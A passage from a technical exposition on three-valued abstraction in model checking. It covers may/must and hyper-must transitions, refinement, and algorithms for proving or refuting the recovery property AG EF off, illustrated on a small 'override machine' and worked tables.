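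Consider the step from "x ≤ 0, even" to "x > 0, odd". For the may question, the prover looks for an even x ≤ 0 such that x + 1 is positive and odd. It finds x = 0, so there is a may transition. For the must question, it looks for an even x ≤ 0 such that x + 1 is *not* both positive and odd. It finds x = −2, so there is no must transition. Working through all the pairs gives five transitions:

| From | To | Kind | Reason |
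|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0, odd | x > 0, even | must | holds for every x in the group |
| x > 0, even | x > 0, odd | must | holds for every x in the group |
| x ≤ 0, odd | x ≤ 0, even | must | x is at most −1, so x + 1 is at most 0 |
| x ≤ 0, even | x ≤ 0, odd | may only | −2 takes it, 0 does not |
| x ≤ 0, even | x > 0, odd | may only | 0 takes it, −2 does not |

The other eleven pairs have no transition. The must question is unnecessary for any pair that the prover has shown to have no may transition, so 21 questions are enough here.

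A prover may run out of time or face arithmetic that it cannot decide. Godefroid and colleagues then treat the missing answer as "satisfiable". The two questions are phrased so that this rule keeps the may transition and drops the must transition, which is safe in both cases. The concrete program still refines the resulting model, because refinement requires enough may transitions and allows only justified must transitions. At worst, a verdict that could have been definite becomes unknown.

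Imprecision can therefore no longer hide a trap. The extra step from {b} to {o}, which hid one in the over-approximation, is only a may transition in a may/must model, so a proof of EF *off* cannot use it.

The last two rows of the table show a limitation. Every even x ≤ 0 becomes odd, but "x ≤ 0, even" has no must transition because the odd results are split between two groups. Godefroid and colleagues address this with Cartesian abstraction, which also allows abstract states that leave some predicates unspecified. If we add the state "odd, sign unspecified", then "x ≤ 0, even" has a must transition to it. This restores the guarantee, but the abstract states now overlap and the model is larger.

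### What the must transitions cost

Godefroid and colleagues claim that computing must transitions takes the same amount of work as computing may transitions, which conventional tools have to do anyway. With n predicates, each abstract state has up to 2ⁿ targets, so finding its successors takes on the order of 2ⁿ prover calls in the worst case for either kind of transition. With Cartesian abstraction, each predicate can be true, false or open, so the bound rises to 3ⁿ for both kinds. Allowing arbitrary unions of the original abstract states would take much more computation, because there can be 2 to the power 2ⁿ such unions.

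"The same cost" here means the same worst-case bound. Computing both may and must transitions can take up to twice as many calls as computing may transitions alone, and the bound doesn't account for how hard each call is.

The claim also depends on Godefroid and colleagues' assumption that the condition "all successors lie outside a′" can be written without quantifiers, which they say is true of the usual programming constructs. This is easy for x = x + 1, where one substitutes x + 1 for x. If the statement instead reads an arbitrary input, the may question is whether some state and input lead into a′, so the prover only has to find two values. The must question is whether there is a state from which *no* input leads into a′, which puts a "for all inputs" inside the search for a state. Such questions are generally harder for provers, although one can list the cases if there are only a few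 possible inputs. This matters particularly for recovery properties, because the path back to a good state often depends on someone choosing the right input, such as the position of the pilot's lever in the landing-gear example.

### The tables for the override machine

The override machine is small enough to work out by hand. In every variant, b can step to itself. The variants differ only in whether b can also step to a1 (repair), to o (cut-off) or to neither (no-repair). The initial abstract state is the group that contains a1. The fact *off* is true in {o} and false in every other group, so no label is unknown.

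In the tables, "must" marks a transition that is both may and must, and a dash means there is no transition.

**Two-state grouping**, with R = {a1, a2, b} and O = {o}:

| Transition | No-repair | Repair | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| R → R | must | must | must |
| R → O | may only | may only | must |
| O → R | – | – | – |
| O → O | must | must | must |

The transition from R to O is may-only in the no-repair and repair variants because b has no direct step to o. In the cut-off variant, a1, a2 and b can all step to o, so it becomes a must transition. The existential abstraction was the same for all three variants, but the must transitions distinguish the cut-off variant from the other two. The no-repair and repair variants still have the same abstract model. AG EF *off* is false in one and true in the other, so no sound method can give a definite verdict from that model.

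**Three-state grouping**, with A = {a1, a2}, B = {b} and O = {o}:

| Transition | No-repair | Repair | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | must | must | must |
| A → B | may only | may only | may only |
| A → O | must | must | must |
| B → A | – | must | – |
| B → B | must | must | must |
| B → O | – | – | must |
| O → A | – | – | – |
| O → B | – | – | – |
| O → O | must | must | must |

All transitions out of B and O are must transitions, because each of these groups has only one member. The transition from A to B is the only one that is may but not must, since a1 can break the channel and a2 cannot. The three variants now have three different models. However, the sealed variant still has the same three-state model as the no-repair variant, including the must transitions, so this model isn't enough to decide whether AG EF *off* holds for either of them.

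## Evaluating the formula as true, false or unknown

To evaluate AG EF *off* on the may/must models of the override machine, we need rules for when each CTL operator is true, false or unknown. The rules follow from what each kind of transition guarantees, and applying them to a recovery property takes four graph searches.

### The rules for each operator

Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Abstract Model Repair*, set out the rules for all of CTL. Their method changes a faulty system until it satisfies a formula, and it makes changes only once the formula is definitely false on the abstract model. These are the rules for the four operators that matter here:

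| Formula | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| EX φ | some must transition leads to a state where φ is true | every may transition leads to a state where φ is false |
| AX φ | every may transition leads to a state where φ is true | some must transition leads to a state where φ is false |
| EF φ | some must path reaches a state where φ is true | φ is false in every state on every may path |
| AG φ | φ is true in every state on every may path | some must path reaches a state where φ is false |

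If neither condition holds, the formula is unknown. A must path uses only must transitions. A may path can use any transition, since every must transition is also a may transition. Both kinds of path include their starting state, so EF φ is true in every state where φ is true.

As in the argument that definite verdicts carry over, proving "some path" or disproving "all paths" requires must transitions, while proving "all paths" or disproving "some path" requires may transitions.

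"And" is true if both parts are true, false if either part is false, and unknown otherwise. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. A model satisfies a formula if the formula is true in every initial state, and violates it if the formula is false in at least one.

Wei and colleagues write the same semantics as a pair of sets, one with the states where the formula is true and one with the states where it is not false. For AG EF p, this gives two copies of the fixpoint form:

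$$U=\nu Y.\,\big((\mu Z.\;p^{+}\lor EX_{must}\,Z)\land AX_{may}\,Y\big)$$

$$O=\nu Y.\,\big((\mu Z.\;p^{?}\lor EX_{may}\,Z)\land AX_{must}\,Y\big)$$

Here p⁺ holds where p is true, and p? holds where p is true or unknown. The subscripts show which transitions each operator uses. AG EF p is true in the states of U, false in the states outside O, and unknown in the states in O but not in U.

### Four graph searches

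U and O don't require general fixpoint machinery. To prove AG EF p:

1. Start from the states where p is true and search backwards along must transitions. Call the states found *recoverable*.
2. Start from the initial states and search forwards along may transitions. If every state found is recoverable, AG EF p is true.

To refute it:

3. Start from the states where p is true or unknown and search backwards along may transitions. The states that this search does not find are *abstract traps*.
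4. Start from the initial states and search forwards along must transitions. If this finds an abstract trap, AG EF p is false.

If both attempts fail, the answer is unknown.

The proof of soundness uses the may and must conditions that relate a concrete state to its abstract partner.

Suppose that step 2 succeeds, and let c be any reachable concrete state. Some sequence of concrete steps leads from an initial state to c. By the may condition, each of these steps has a matching may transition, so c has a partner among the abstract states found in step 2. That partner is recoverable, so a must path leads from it to an abstract state where p is true. By the must condition, concrete steps from c can match this path one transition at a time. The last abstract state has a definite label, so p is also true in the concrete state reached. EF p therefore holds in c, and since c was any reachable state,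 AG EF p holds.

Suppose that step 4 finds an abstract trap. A must path leads to it from an initial abstract state that is the partner of some initial concrete state. By the must condition, the system can follow this path from that concrete state to a concrete state d whose partner is the trap. If d could reach a state where p is true, the may condition would give a matching may path from the trap to a partner of that state. Because definite labels carry over, p would be labelled true or unknown in that partner. But then the backward search in step 3 would have found the trap. So d can't reach a state where p is true, and AG EF p fails.

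A sequence of may transitions does not always correspond to a real path. In step 2, an unreal path can only add states to check, and in step 3, it can only hide a trap. The worst outcome is therefore an unknown where a more precise model would have given true or false.

Each search visits every state and transition at most once, so the running time is linear in the number of states plus the number of may transitions. Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*, give a similar bound for all of CTL on models with unknown labels. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the total number of states and transitions. The two-valued algorithm they started from has the same bound, so the third truth value adds at most a constant factor.

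### The verdicts on the override machine

In the no-repair variant with the two-state grouping, step 1 starts from O and finds no must transition from the running group R to O, so only O is recoverable. Step 2 starts in R, which is not recoverable, so the proof fails. Step 3 searches backwards from O along may transitions and finds R, so there are no abstract traps. The refutation therefore fails too, and the answer is unknown.

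The repair variant has the same two-state model, so it gets the same answer. In the cut-off variant, R is recoverable because it has a must transition to O, so two abstract states are enough to prove AG EF *off*.

With the three-state grouping, the repair variant has a must path from B through A to O, so all three states are recoverable and the formula is true. In the no-repair variant, A and O are recoverable but B is not. Step 2 reaches B through the may-only transition from A, and step 3 correctly identifies B as an abstract trap. Step 4 cannot use a may-only transition to reach B, so the answer remains unknown.

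Once a1 and a2 are separate, a1 has a must transition to b. Step 4 follows this transition, so AG EF *off* is false. The sealed variant, in which the machine starts in a2 and can't reach a1, also needs this separation. With it, step 2 finds only a2 and o, both recoverable, so the formula is true.

| Variant | Two-state grouping | Three-state grouping | a1 and a2 separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-repair | unknown | unknown | false |
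| Repair | unknown | true | true |
| Cut-off | true | true | true |
| Sealed | unknown | unknown | true |

The four combinations of variant and grouping for which one-sided abstractions gave a wrong verdict are all unknown in this table.

### Two runs of an ordinary model checker

Bruns and Godefroid, in *Generalized Model Checking*, reduce three-valued evaluation to two runs of an ordinary two-valued model checker, for models that have unknown labels but only one kind of transition. The pessimistic run changes every unknown label to false, and the optimistic run changes them all to true. The formula is true if the pessimistic run returns true, false if the optimistic run returns false, and unknown otherwise.

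In the pessimistic run, changing an unknown q to false would make ¬q true, which is the optimistic choice. Bruns and Godefroid therefore push all negations inwards, then replace each ¬q with a new basic fact whose label is always the opposite of q's. Where q is unknown, the new fact is unknown too, so the pessimistic run can set both to false.

The override machine fits this setting if we group its states by whether the machine still responds to the operator. The responsive group is {a1, a2}, and the unresponsive group is {b, o}. In the no-repair variant, the responsive group has transitions to itself and to the unresponsive group, which has a transition only to itself. All three are must transitions, so the only uncertainty is the label *off*, which is true in o and false in b. The pessimistic run treats *off* as false in the unresponsive group and returns false, while the optimistic run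 treats it as true there and returns true. The answer is therefore unknown. This is correct because the cut-off variant has the same model under this grouping.

The same reduction works for a search that ran out of memory before visiting every state. In their earlier paper, Bruns and Godefroid represent all unexplored states by one extra state, and every unexplored transition leads to it. Every label in this state is unknown, and its only transition leads back to itself. If the extra state is reachable, the pessimistic run cannot prove AG EF p, because it treats p as false there forever. But the optimistic run can still refute the formula if the explored part contains a complete trap. In the no-repair variant, for example, a search that has visited a1 and b and found that b's only transition leads back to b can refute AG EF *off*, however much of the system remains unexplored.

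May-only transitions make the reduction harder. In Godefroid's later survey, the pessimistic run uses all may transitions and the optimistic run uses only must transitions. This is correct for AX but not for EX, because a pessimistic evaluation of EX should not rely on a step that some states can't take. In the two-state model of the no-repair variant, the pessimistic run would use the may-only transition from R to O and return true, although AG EF *off* is false.

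The translation by Godefroid and Jagadeesan from may/must models to models with unknown labels avoids this error. It adds a fact, here called m, that is unknown only in the copies that may-only transitions enter. The formula has to change too, with EX φ becoming EX(m ∧ φ) and AX φ becoming AX(¬m ∨ φ). Where m is unknown, the pessimistic run sets both m and its negation to false, so EX can use only must transitions, while AX has to check every may transition. In the optimistic run, EX can use every may transition and AX has to check only the must transitions.

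Alternatively, a mu-calculus model checker that accepts named actions can evaluate the formulas for U and O directly. The user enters each must transition twice, once named "must" and once named "may", and each may-only transition once, named "may".

### When every fitting system agrees but the answer is unknown

The rules can evaluate a formula as unknown even when the model contains enough information to decide it. For example, if p is unknown in some state, so is p ∨ ¬p, although it is true whatever the value of p. The rules evaluate each half separately and then combine the results, which loses the information that both halves depend on the same p.

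This can also happen with formulas that are not trivially true or false. Godefroid and Huth (2005), in *Model Checking Vs. Generalized Model Checking*, use a short program that sets two variables, x and y, to 1 and 0, then to 2·f(x) and f(y) for some function f, then back to 1 and 0. The property is that y is odd at some point and that, at every point, x is odd or y is even. After the second assignment, x is even, but the parity of y is unknown. Both parts of the property therefore evaluate to unknown, and so does the whole. Yet the property is false in either case. If y is odd there, the second part fails, and if y is even, y is never odd, so the first part fails.

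Uncertain transitions can have the same effect. Godefroid and Jagadeesan give an example in *Automatic Abstraction Using Generalized Model Checking*, where p and q are both true in a state whose only transition is a may-only transition to a state where both are false. The formula AX p ∧ ¬AX q is unknown in the first state, even though it is false whether or not a concrete system has the transition. If the system has it, AX p is false. If it doesn't, AX q is true because there is no next state to violate it, so ¬AX q is false.

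Bruns and Godefroid define the thorough semantics to remove this loss. A *completion* of an abstract model is a fully specified system that refines it. Under the thorough semantics, a formula is true if every completion satisfies it, false if no completion does, and unknown only if some completions satisfy it and others do not. Generalized model checking is the problem of deciding whether at least one completion satisfies a given formula. Solving it for both the formula and its negation gives the thorough verdict.

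Ordinary model checking and satisfiability are both extreme cases of generalized model checking. If the model has no uncertainty, it has one completion up to bisimulation, so the problem is ordinary model checking. If the model is a single state with a loop and every label unknown, every system is a completion. The problem is then to decide whether some system satisfies the formula, which is satisfiability.

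Because it includes satisfiability, generalized model checking is expensive in the length of the formula. For CTL, Bruns and Godefroid prove that it is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Their algorithm takes time

$$O\big(|S|^2\cdot 2^{O(|\varphi|)}\big)$$

where |S| is the number of abstract states and |φ| the length of the formula. For the mu-calculus, generalized model checking has the same complexity as satisfiability, which Godefroid's survey also lists as EXPTIME-complete in the length of the formula. Ordinary model checking is linear in the length of the formula for CTL. For the mu-calculus it lies in NP ∩ co-NP, the class of problems where both a "yes" and a "no" have short certificates.

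AG EF p is very short, so the exponential factor matters less here than the quadratic growth in running time with the number of states. Godefroid and Jagadeesan still consider the extra check worthwhile, because refinement can make an abstraction exponentially larger. They propose running ordinary three-valued model checking first, then generalized model checking if the answer is unknown, and refining the abstraction only if the answer is still unknown.

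A formula can sometimes be replaced by another for which ordinary three-valued evaluation already gives the more precise answer. Godefroid and Huth call the replacement a semantic minimization. They prove that every mu-calculus formula has one in the mu-calculus, although it can be much longer than the original. CTL formulas also have semantic minimizations in the mu-calculus, but not always in CTL. If a formula is its own semantic minimization, generalized model checking is no more precise than ordinary checking.

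### Whether AG EF can suffer this loss

If only labels are uncertain, evaluating AG EF p returns unknown only when some completions of the abstract model satisfy the formula and others don't. Godefroid and Huth prove that a formula is its own semantic minimization if, after all negations have moved inwards, no basic fact occurs both with and without a negation. AG EF p meets this condition because p occurs only once. The result also follows directly from the two runs. If the answer is unknown, the optimistic run returned true and the pessimistic run returned false, and each run used a completion of the abstract model, so two completions disagree.

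If transitions are uncertain, the loss can also occur for AG EF p. The translated formula contains m unnegated in its EF part and negated in its AG part, so Godefroid and Huth's condition no longer applies.

Another machine with an override channel restarts by itself after someone switches it off, and then ignores the channel. It has three abstract states: R (running), O (off) and L (running and locked). R has a must transition to itself and a may-only transition to O. O has a must transition to L, and L has a must transition to itself. There are no other transitions, and the machine starts in R.

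Only O is recoverable, so the proof of AG EF *off* fails. L is the only abstract trap, and no must path leads there from R, so the refutation also fails. The answer is therefore unknown, even though the formula is false in every completion. If no reachable running state can step to O, the machine can never be off. If one can, the machine can go from there to O and then to L, where it is stuck. The refutation does not detect this because step 3 includes the transition from R to O as a possible way to recover and step 4 leaves it out, although no concrete machine can both have and lack that step.

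AG EF p can also be unknown when every completion satisfies it. Suppose p means that a machine is off. Its two off states, o1 and o2, are separate abstract states with loops, and a third abstract state, W, groups the states in which the machine is shutting down. Some states in W step only to o1 and the others only to o2, so both transitions out of W are may-only. W is therefore not recoverable, and the answer is unknown. Yet every completion satisfies the formula, because every concrete state has at least one step and every possible step from W leads to an off state.

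For AG EF p, a slight change to the searches removes both kinds of loss, so the general algorithm isn't necessary. Step 1 now also counts a state as recoverable if *all* its may transitions lead to recoverable states. This is sound because every concrete state has a next state. It is also as precise as possible. Any state that is still not recoverable has a may transition to another such state, and all its must transitions lead to such states. A completion can therefore keep only the transitions among these states and make p false in all of them, so that p can never be reached from them. If step 2 reaches one of these states, some completion violates the formula, so "true" would be wrong.

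For the refutation, start with all abstract states and keep deleting any state to which at least one of these conditions applies:

- no may path through the remaining states leads from it to a state where p is true or unknown;
- it has a must transition to a deleted state;
- all its may transitions lead to deleted states.

AG EF p is false if this deletes an initial state. In the locked machine example, L is deleted first because it cannot reach O. O is deleted next because it has a must transition to L. R then has only its own loop left and cannot reach *off*, so it is deleted too.

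The deletions are sound because a concrete state that satisfies AG EF p can reach p along a path on which every state also satisfies AG EF p. The matching may path therefore contains no deleted state. Conversely, if no initial state is deleted, keeping only the transitions between the remaining states and making p true wherever it was unknown gives a completion that satisfies the formula, so "false" would be the wrong result.

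The improved proof search still takes linear time if the program keeps a count, for each state, of the may transitions that do not yet lead to a recoverable state. The deletions can take longer, because each round may require a new search for paths to p. In the worst case, they take time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the size of the model.

These improvements do not change any verdict in the table for the override machine. Each unknown there belongs to a model shared by variants that differ in whether they satisfy AG EF *off*. Generalized model checking would therefore also return unknown, and settling these cases requires a more detailed model.

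## Refining the model when the answer is unknown

An unknown verdict means that the abstract model is too coarse to decide the formula, so some abstract state has to be split. CEGAR chooses the state by replaying a counterexample, but an unknown verdict does not come with one, and it gives no reason to expect "false" rather than "true". In *A Game-Based Framework for CTL Counter-Examples and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement*, Shoham and Grumberg instead trace the unknown verdict back to where it first arose and split the state there.

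### Tracing an unknown to its cause

The method treats model checking as a game between a prover, who tries to show that the formula is true, and a refuter, who tries to show that it is false. Each position pairs an abstract state with the part of the formula being checked there. For AG EF p, these parts come from the expansion laws, which turn AG EF p into EF p ∧ AX AG EF p, and EF p into p ∨ EX EF p. The prover moves at ∨ and EX, and the refuter at ∧ and AX. A move at EX or AX follows a transition to another abstract state. A player has to use must transitions to win, but can stop the opponent from winning with may-only transitions. If neither player can force a win, the formula's value is unknown.

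In practice, a program marks every position as true, false or unknown. It starts from the basic facts and works backwards using the three-valued rules for each operator. Some positions stay unmarked because they lie on cycles, and the program treats these according to the operator:

- On a cycle for EF p, it marks a position unknown if a may transition could still lead to a position marked true or unknown. When no more positions qualify, it marks the rest false, because going round the cycle forever never reaches p.
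- On a cycle for AG, it marks a position unknown if it could lead to a position marked false or unknown, and then marks the rest true.

Whenever the program marks a position unknown, it checks whether one of the next positions is already unknown. If so, it records that next position as the reason. If not, the unknown starts at the current position, which Shoham and Grumberg call a *failure node*. To find the cause of an unknown verdict, the program follows the recorded reasons from the initial position until it reaches a failure node.

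For AG EF p, there are three kinds of failure node, and each determines how to split the abstract state:

1. The label p is unknown. Separate the concrete states where p holds from those where it doesn't.
2. EX EF p is unknown because a may-only transition leads to a state where EF p is true. Separate the concrete states that have such a step from those that don't.
3. AX AG EF p is unknown because a may-only transition leads to a state where AG EF p is false. Again, separate the concrete states that have such a step from those that don't.

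Shoham and Grumberg need one more case for formulas with AF or EG, but it can't occur for AG EF p.

Sometimes one side of the split is empty. If every concrete state has the step, the program can replace the unknown with a definite verdict. If none has it, the program deletes the may transition. This deletion would correct the no-repair variant of the override machine, where an imprecise construction added a step from {b} to {o} that b can't take.

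After each split, the program builds the refined model and checks it again, keeping the verdicts that were already true or false and examining only the rest. If the concrete model is finite, the procedure always ends with a definite answer. Running an ordinary model checker twice, once pessimistically and once optimistically, would give the same three-valued verdict, but Shoham and Grumberg point out that this approach loses information about where the unknown result arose.

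On the no-repair variant, the method takes three rounds:

1. In the two-state grouping, EF *off* is unknown in the running group {a1, a2, b}. The trace ends at EX EF *off*, where a may-only transition leads to {o}. States a1 and a2 have this step and b doesn't, so the program separates b from the other two.
2. In the three-state grouping, the trace ends at AX AG EF *off* in {a1, a2}, where a may-only transition leads to the trap {b}. State a1 has this step and a2 doesn't, so the program separates them.
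3. Now a1 has a must transition to b, and AG EF *off* is false.

The repair variant needs only the first split, and the sealed variant needs both. The method therefore produces the groupings in the earlier tables automatically.

Shoham and Grumberg's *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL* adapts the method to symbolic model checkers, which store sets of states in a compact data structure called a binary decision diagram (BDD). This version finds the cause from the order in which abstract states became unknown during the fixpoint computation, without building the game. Shoham and Grumberg prove that the cause is always either an unknown label or a may transition that is not a must transition.

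### How splitting can lose a proof

Suppose the cut-off variant has two off states, o1 and o2. State a1 can step to o1, while a2 and b can step to o2. Both off states step only to themselves, and all other steps stay the same. If we group the off states as O, the running group R = {a1, a2, b} has a must transition to O, because every state in R has a step into O. AG EF *off* is therefore true.

If we split O into {o1} and {o2}, both transitions from R to the off states are may-only, because only a1 can step to o1, and only a2 and b can step to o2. R then no longer has a must path to an off state, so AG EF *off* becomes unknown. Counting a state as recoverable when all its may transitions lead to recoverable states doesn't help, because R also has a transition to itself.

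The new model describes the same concrete machine in more detail, yet we can prove less with it. Splitting the source of a must transition is harmless because both halves keep the transition. Splitting the target can destroy it, because some of the source's concrete states might step only into one half and some only into the other. This problem doesn't arise for ACTL formulas on an over-approximation, because those proofs use only may transitions, and every may transition after a split corresponds to one in the coarser model.

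Tools often refine a model by adding a predicate, which splits abstract states throughout it, including ones that caused no trouble. O can therefore be split even when the formula is already proved. Keeping old verdicts protects what was already proved, but a lost transition can still block an unfinished proof.

Shoham and Grumberg illustrate this with a short program that takes a positive integer x and adds 1 or 2, depending on how large x is. A loop then sets x to −1 if x is odd and adds 1 if x is even. From any positive starting value, x eventually becomes −1, so EF(x ≤ 0) is true. Checking an abstraction that records only the program location and whether x ≤ 0 gives the answer "unknown", because some positive values become negative in the next round of the loop and others don't.

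The sensible refinement is to separate odd values from even ones. This works inside the loop, where odd values have a must transition to x ≤ 0 and even values have one to odd values. But the split removes the must transition from the start into the loop, because both odd and even starts can lead to an odd or an even value, depending on whether the program adds 2 or 1. EF(x ≤ 0) therefore stays unknown, and EX(x > 0), which was true in the coarser model, becomes unknown.

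### Hyper-must transitions

The lost guarantee is that each state in R can step to o1 *or* to o2. A hyper-must transition can express this because its target is a set of abstract states:

$$a \xrightarrow{\;must\;} \{a_1,\dots,a_n\} \iff \forall c \in a\;\; \exists c' \in a_1\cup\dots\cup a_n :\; c \to c'$$

EX φ is true in state a if some hyper-must transition leads from a to a set of states where φ is true in every one. In the cut-off variant, R has a hyper-must transition to the set containing {o1} and {o2}. Since *off* is true in both, EF *off* is true in R, which restores the proof. In the program, each start state has a hyper-must transition to the set containing the odd and even loop states. From those states, must transitions lead to x ≤ 0, so EF(x ≤ 0) is now true.

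Larsen and Xinxin used transitions of this kind in a 1990 paper on solving equations with modal transition systems. Shoham and Grumberg brought them into abstraction refinement for CTL. They prove that if the model includes every may and hyper-must transition that the concrete system justifies, splitting is always a monotone refinement, meaning no definite verdict turns back into unknown.

The difficulty is the number of possible targets. With k abstract states, there are 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty sets that a hyper-must transition could lead to. A program can discard a transition if another one from the same state leads to a smaller set contained in the first, but the number can still be exponential. Shoham and Grumberg therefore don't compute all of them. They collect hyper-must transitions from three sources that need no extra calls to a theorem prover:

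- In the initial model, each abstract state gets a hyper-must transition to the set of all its may successors. This is justified because every concrete state has a next state.
- When an abstract state splits, each part inherits the old must transitions. The new target contains all the parts of the old target, except those to which the source has no may transition.
- When the program splits a state according to which concrete states have a certain step, the part that has the step gets a hyper-must transition to all the parts of the step's target.

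This is enough to make refinement monotone, and for finite concrete models the procedure still ends with a definite answer. However, the inherited transitions may include some that are useless for a particular proof and omit one that it needs.

Shoham and Grumberg's *3-Valued Abstraction* solves this by computing hyper-must transitions only when the proof needs them. For a recovery property, the program keeps a set of abstract states already known to be recoverable. Each time a successor of an abstract state *a* joins this set, the program checks whether every concrete state in *a* has a step into some member of the set. If so, *a* is recoverable too. The program doesn't need to try other combinations of targets, because a smaller set could only make the condition harder to meet.

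Each pair of abstract states leads to at most one such question, so there are at most k² questions rather than exponentially many. The algorithm takes on the order of k² · |φ| steps, where |φ| is the length of the formula, and is as precise as if all hyper-must transitions were present. It covers the alternation-free mu-calculus, in which no fixpoint depends on the variable of another, and which includes AG EF p. However, the k² bound limits only the number of questions, and each may still be hard for the theorem prover.

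If the groups don't overlap, a model with all the justified may and hyper-must transitions is as precise as any abstract model with the same groups can be under ordinary three-valued evaluation. With overlapping groups, the may transitions can also lose information. Suppose a state's only successor belongs to two groups. In one, p is true and q is unknown, and in the other, q is true and p is unknown. A may transition only to the first group proves AX p but not AX q, one only to the second proves AX q but not AX p, and having both proves neither. Shoham and Grumberg restore the precision by allowing several alternative sets of may successors, each covering everything the state can do.

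### Keeping the old states

Godefroid and colleagues proposed an older remedy, which keeps each abstract state in the model after splitting it. In the cut-off variant, the refined model contains O as well as {o1} and {o2}, so R keeps its must transition to O, and AG EF *off* stays true. However, the model is larger and its states overlap.

This always preserves old verdicts, but the program can't always combine them with what the split has revealed. In the example with odd and even values, the start keeps its must transition to the old loop state, "x > 0", where EF(x ≤ 0) was unknown. The split shows how to get from odd and even values to x ≤ 0, but the start has no must transition to either of the new states. Shoham and Grumberg use this example to argue for hyper-must transitions.

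Wei and colleagues keep the wide states and change the evaluation. Before evaluating EX φ, their method counts φ as true in a wide state if φ is true in narrower states that together contain all of the wide state's concrete states. In the example, EF(x ≤ 0) becomes true for odd values, then for even values, and so for "x > 0". It is then also true at the start, which has a must transition to "x > 0". Wei and colleagues call this evaluation the reduced inductive semantics and prove that it makes a model with ordinary must transitions into wide states exactly as precise as the equivalent model with hyper-must transitions.

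The extra operation costs little in a symbolic model checker. It has the same complexity as existential quantification, one of the standard BDD operations. Wei and colleagues tested it on programs that repeat the odd-and-even example for up to 250 integer variables:

| Question, with 250 variables | Standard evaluation | Reduced semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Can the program reach its last loop? | 29 s; one of two verdicts unknown | 55 s; both true |
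| Can it run forever with some variable always positive? | 1,109 s; both false | 547 s; both false |

Each cell gives two verdicts, one for each of two sets of initial states. The reduced semantics also needs a smaller model, with about 1.3 million BDD nodes instead of 2.3 million, because it can leave out transitions that the standard evaluation requires. These tests cover EF and EG properties on two artificial families of programs, so they don't show how the method performs on AG EF.

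A tool can also keep refinement monotone without any of these additions by splitting the system's inputs rather than its states, as Onderka and Ratschan's does.

### Backward must transitions

The usual refutation of AG EF p follows must transitions from an initial state to a trap. These hold for *every* concrete state in the source, which is more than a refutation needs, since one bad run is enough. Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh, in *Abstraction for Falsification*, therefore add a second kind of guarantee, which runs in the other direction. There is a backward must transition from a to a′ if every concrete state in a′ has a predecessor in a:

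$$a \xrightarrow{\;must^-\;} a' \iff \forall c' \in a'\;\; \exists c \in a :\; c \to c'$$

Their example is the statement x = x − 3 with the predicate "x > 6". The transition from "x > 6" to itself is not a must transition, because 7, 8 and 9 become 4, 5 and 6. But it is a backward must transition, because every number above 6 is the result of subtracting 3 from a larger number. Hyper-must transitions can't express this backward property.

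With backward must transitions, an unknown can become a weaker kind of definite answer. Ball and colleagues add three truth values to true, false and unknown. A formula can be true in at least one of the concrete states that an abstract state represents, false in at least one of them, or true in at least one and false in at least one other. If p and q are each true in at least one of these concrete states, p ∧ q is still unknown, because the two states may be different.

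Backward and forward must transitions can be combined only if the backward ones come first. If backward must transitions lead from a to m, and forward must transitions lead from m to t, then every concrete state in m can be reached from some state in a and can reach some state in t, so there is a concrete path from a to t. If the forward transitions come first, such a path is not guaranteed, because the states in m that are reachable from a might not be the ones that lead to t.

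For recovery properties, one path of this kind is enough, because every concrete state in an abstract trap is a trap. But the path starts from *some* concrete state in a, which may not be an initial state. In the three-state grouping of the no-repair variant, {a1, a2} has a backward must transition to {b}, because a1 is a predecessor of b. If the machine could start in either a1 or a2, this transition would refute AG EF *off* without another split. The sealed variant has the same backward transition, but there the machine starts in a2 and never reaches b, so the refutation is sound only if every concrete state in the starting group is initial.

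Ball and colleagues also attach conditions to must transitions that hold only for part of a group. In one of their examples, a program adds 3 to x if x < 6, then subtracts 3 if the result is above 7. The goal is to determine whether a run can do both and end with x < 6. Neither the step from "x < 6" to "x > 7" nor the step back is a must transition in either direction. But every state with x > 7 that also satisfies x < 9 has a predecessor with x < 6 and leads back to x < 6. The value x = 8 satisfies both x > 7 and x < 9, so there is such a run, from 5 to 8 and back to 5. A tool can work out these conditions from the program text while it builds the model.

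Splitting the source of a backward must transition can destroy it, but splitting the target does no harm. The reverse is true of forward must transitions. Backward must transitions also don't help to prove EF p for a whole group, because that requires a path from every state in the group.

### How many abstract states a proof needs

A small model can't prove a long recovery, even with hyper-must transitions. Suppose a model has k abstract states and proves EF p in one of them using ordinary must transitions. The shortest must path from that state to one where p is true visits no abstract state twice, so it has at most k − 1 transitions. Each transition guarantees one concrete step, so every concrete state represented by the starting abstract state can reach p in at most k − 1 steps.

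Hyper-must transitions give the same limit. The fixpoint computation for EF p first adds the abstract states where p is true, and each later round adds at least one more, so there are at most k − 1 later rounds. Each concrete state in an abstract state added in a later round can step into an abstract state added earlier, so it can reach p in at most k − 1 steps. The reduced semantics of Wei and colleagues doesn't change this limit, because counting a formula as true in a wide state adds no steps.

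Let d(c) be the smallest number of steps from a concrete state c to a state where p holds. If the model proves AG EF p, then

$$d(c) \le k-1 \quad\text{for every reachable } c.$$

So if recovery from some reachable state takes at least N steps, the proof needs at least N + 1 abstract states.

In the repair variant, the shortest way from b to o goes through a1 and takes two steps. A proof therefore needs at least three abstract states, which is why the two-state grouping returns unknown and the three-state grouping returns true. If switching the machine off after a repair required a thousand-step countdown, no model with a thousand abstract states could prove that the machine can always be switched off.

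The limit is close to exact. If recovery from every reachable state takes at most N steps, we can group the reachable states by their distance from p and put all unreachable states in one more group. Every state at distance i has a step to some state at distance i − 1, so ordinary must transitions connect the groups, which is enough to prove AG EF p on the model. In the repair variant, this produces the three-state grouping. This shows only that a suitable model exists, not how to find it, because someone who knew all the distances wouldn't need the abstraction.

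It follows that a finite model with one-step must transitions can prove AG EF p if and only if there is a fixed bound on the number of steps recovery takes. Some systems can always recover but have no such bound. One example is a timer whose state is a number x. When x is 0, someone can set it to any natural number, and when x is positive, it goes down by 1 at each step. The timer always gets back to 0, but recovery from n takes n steps and n can be arbitrarily large, so no finite model of this kind proves AG EF(x = 0).

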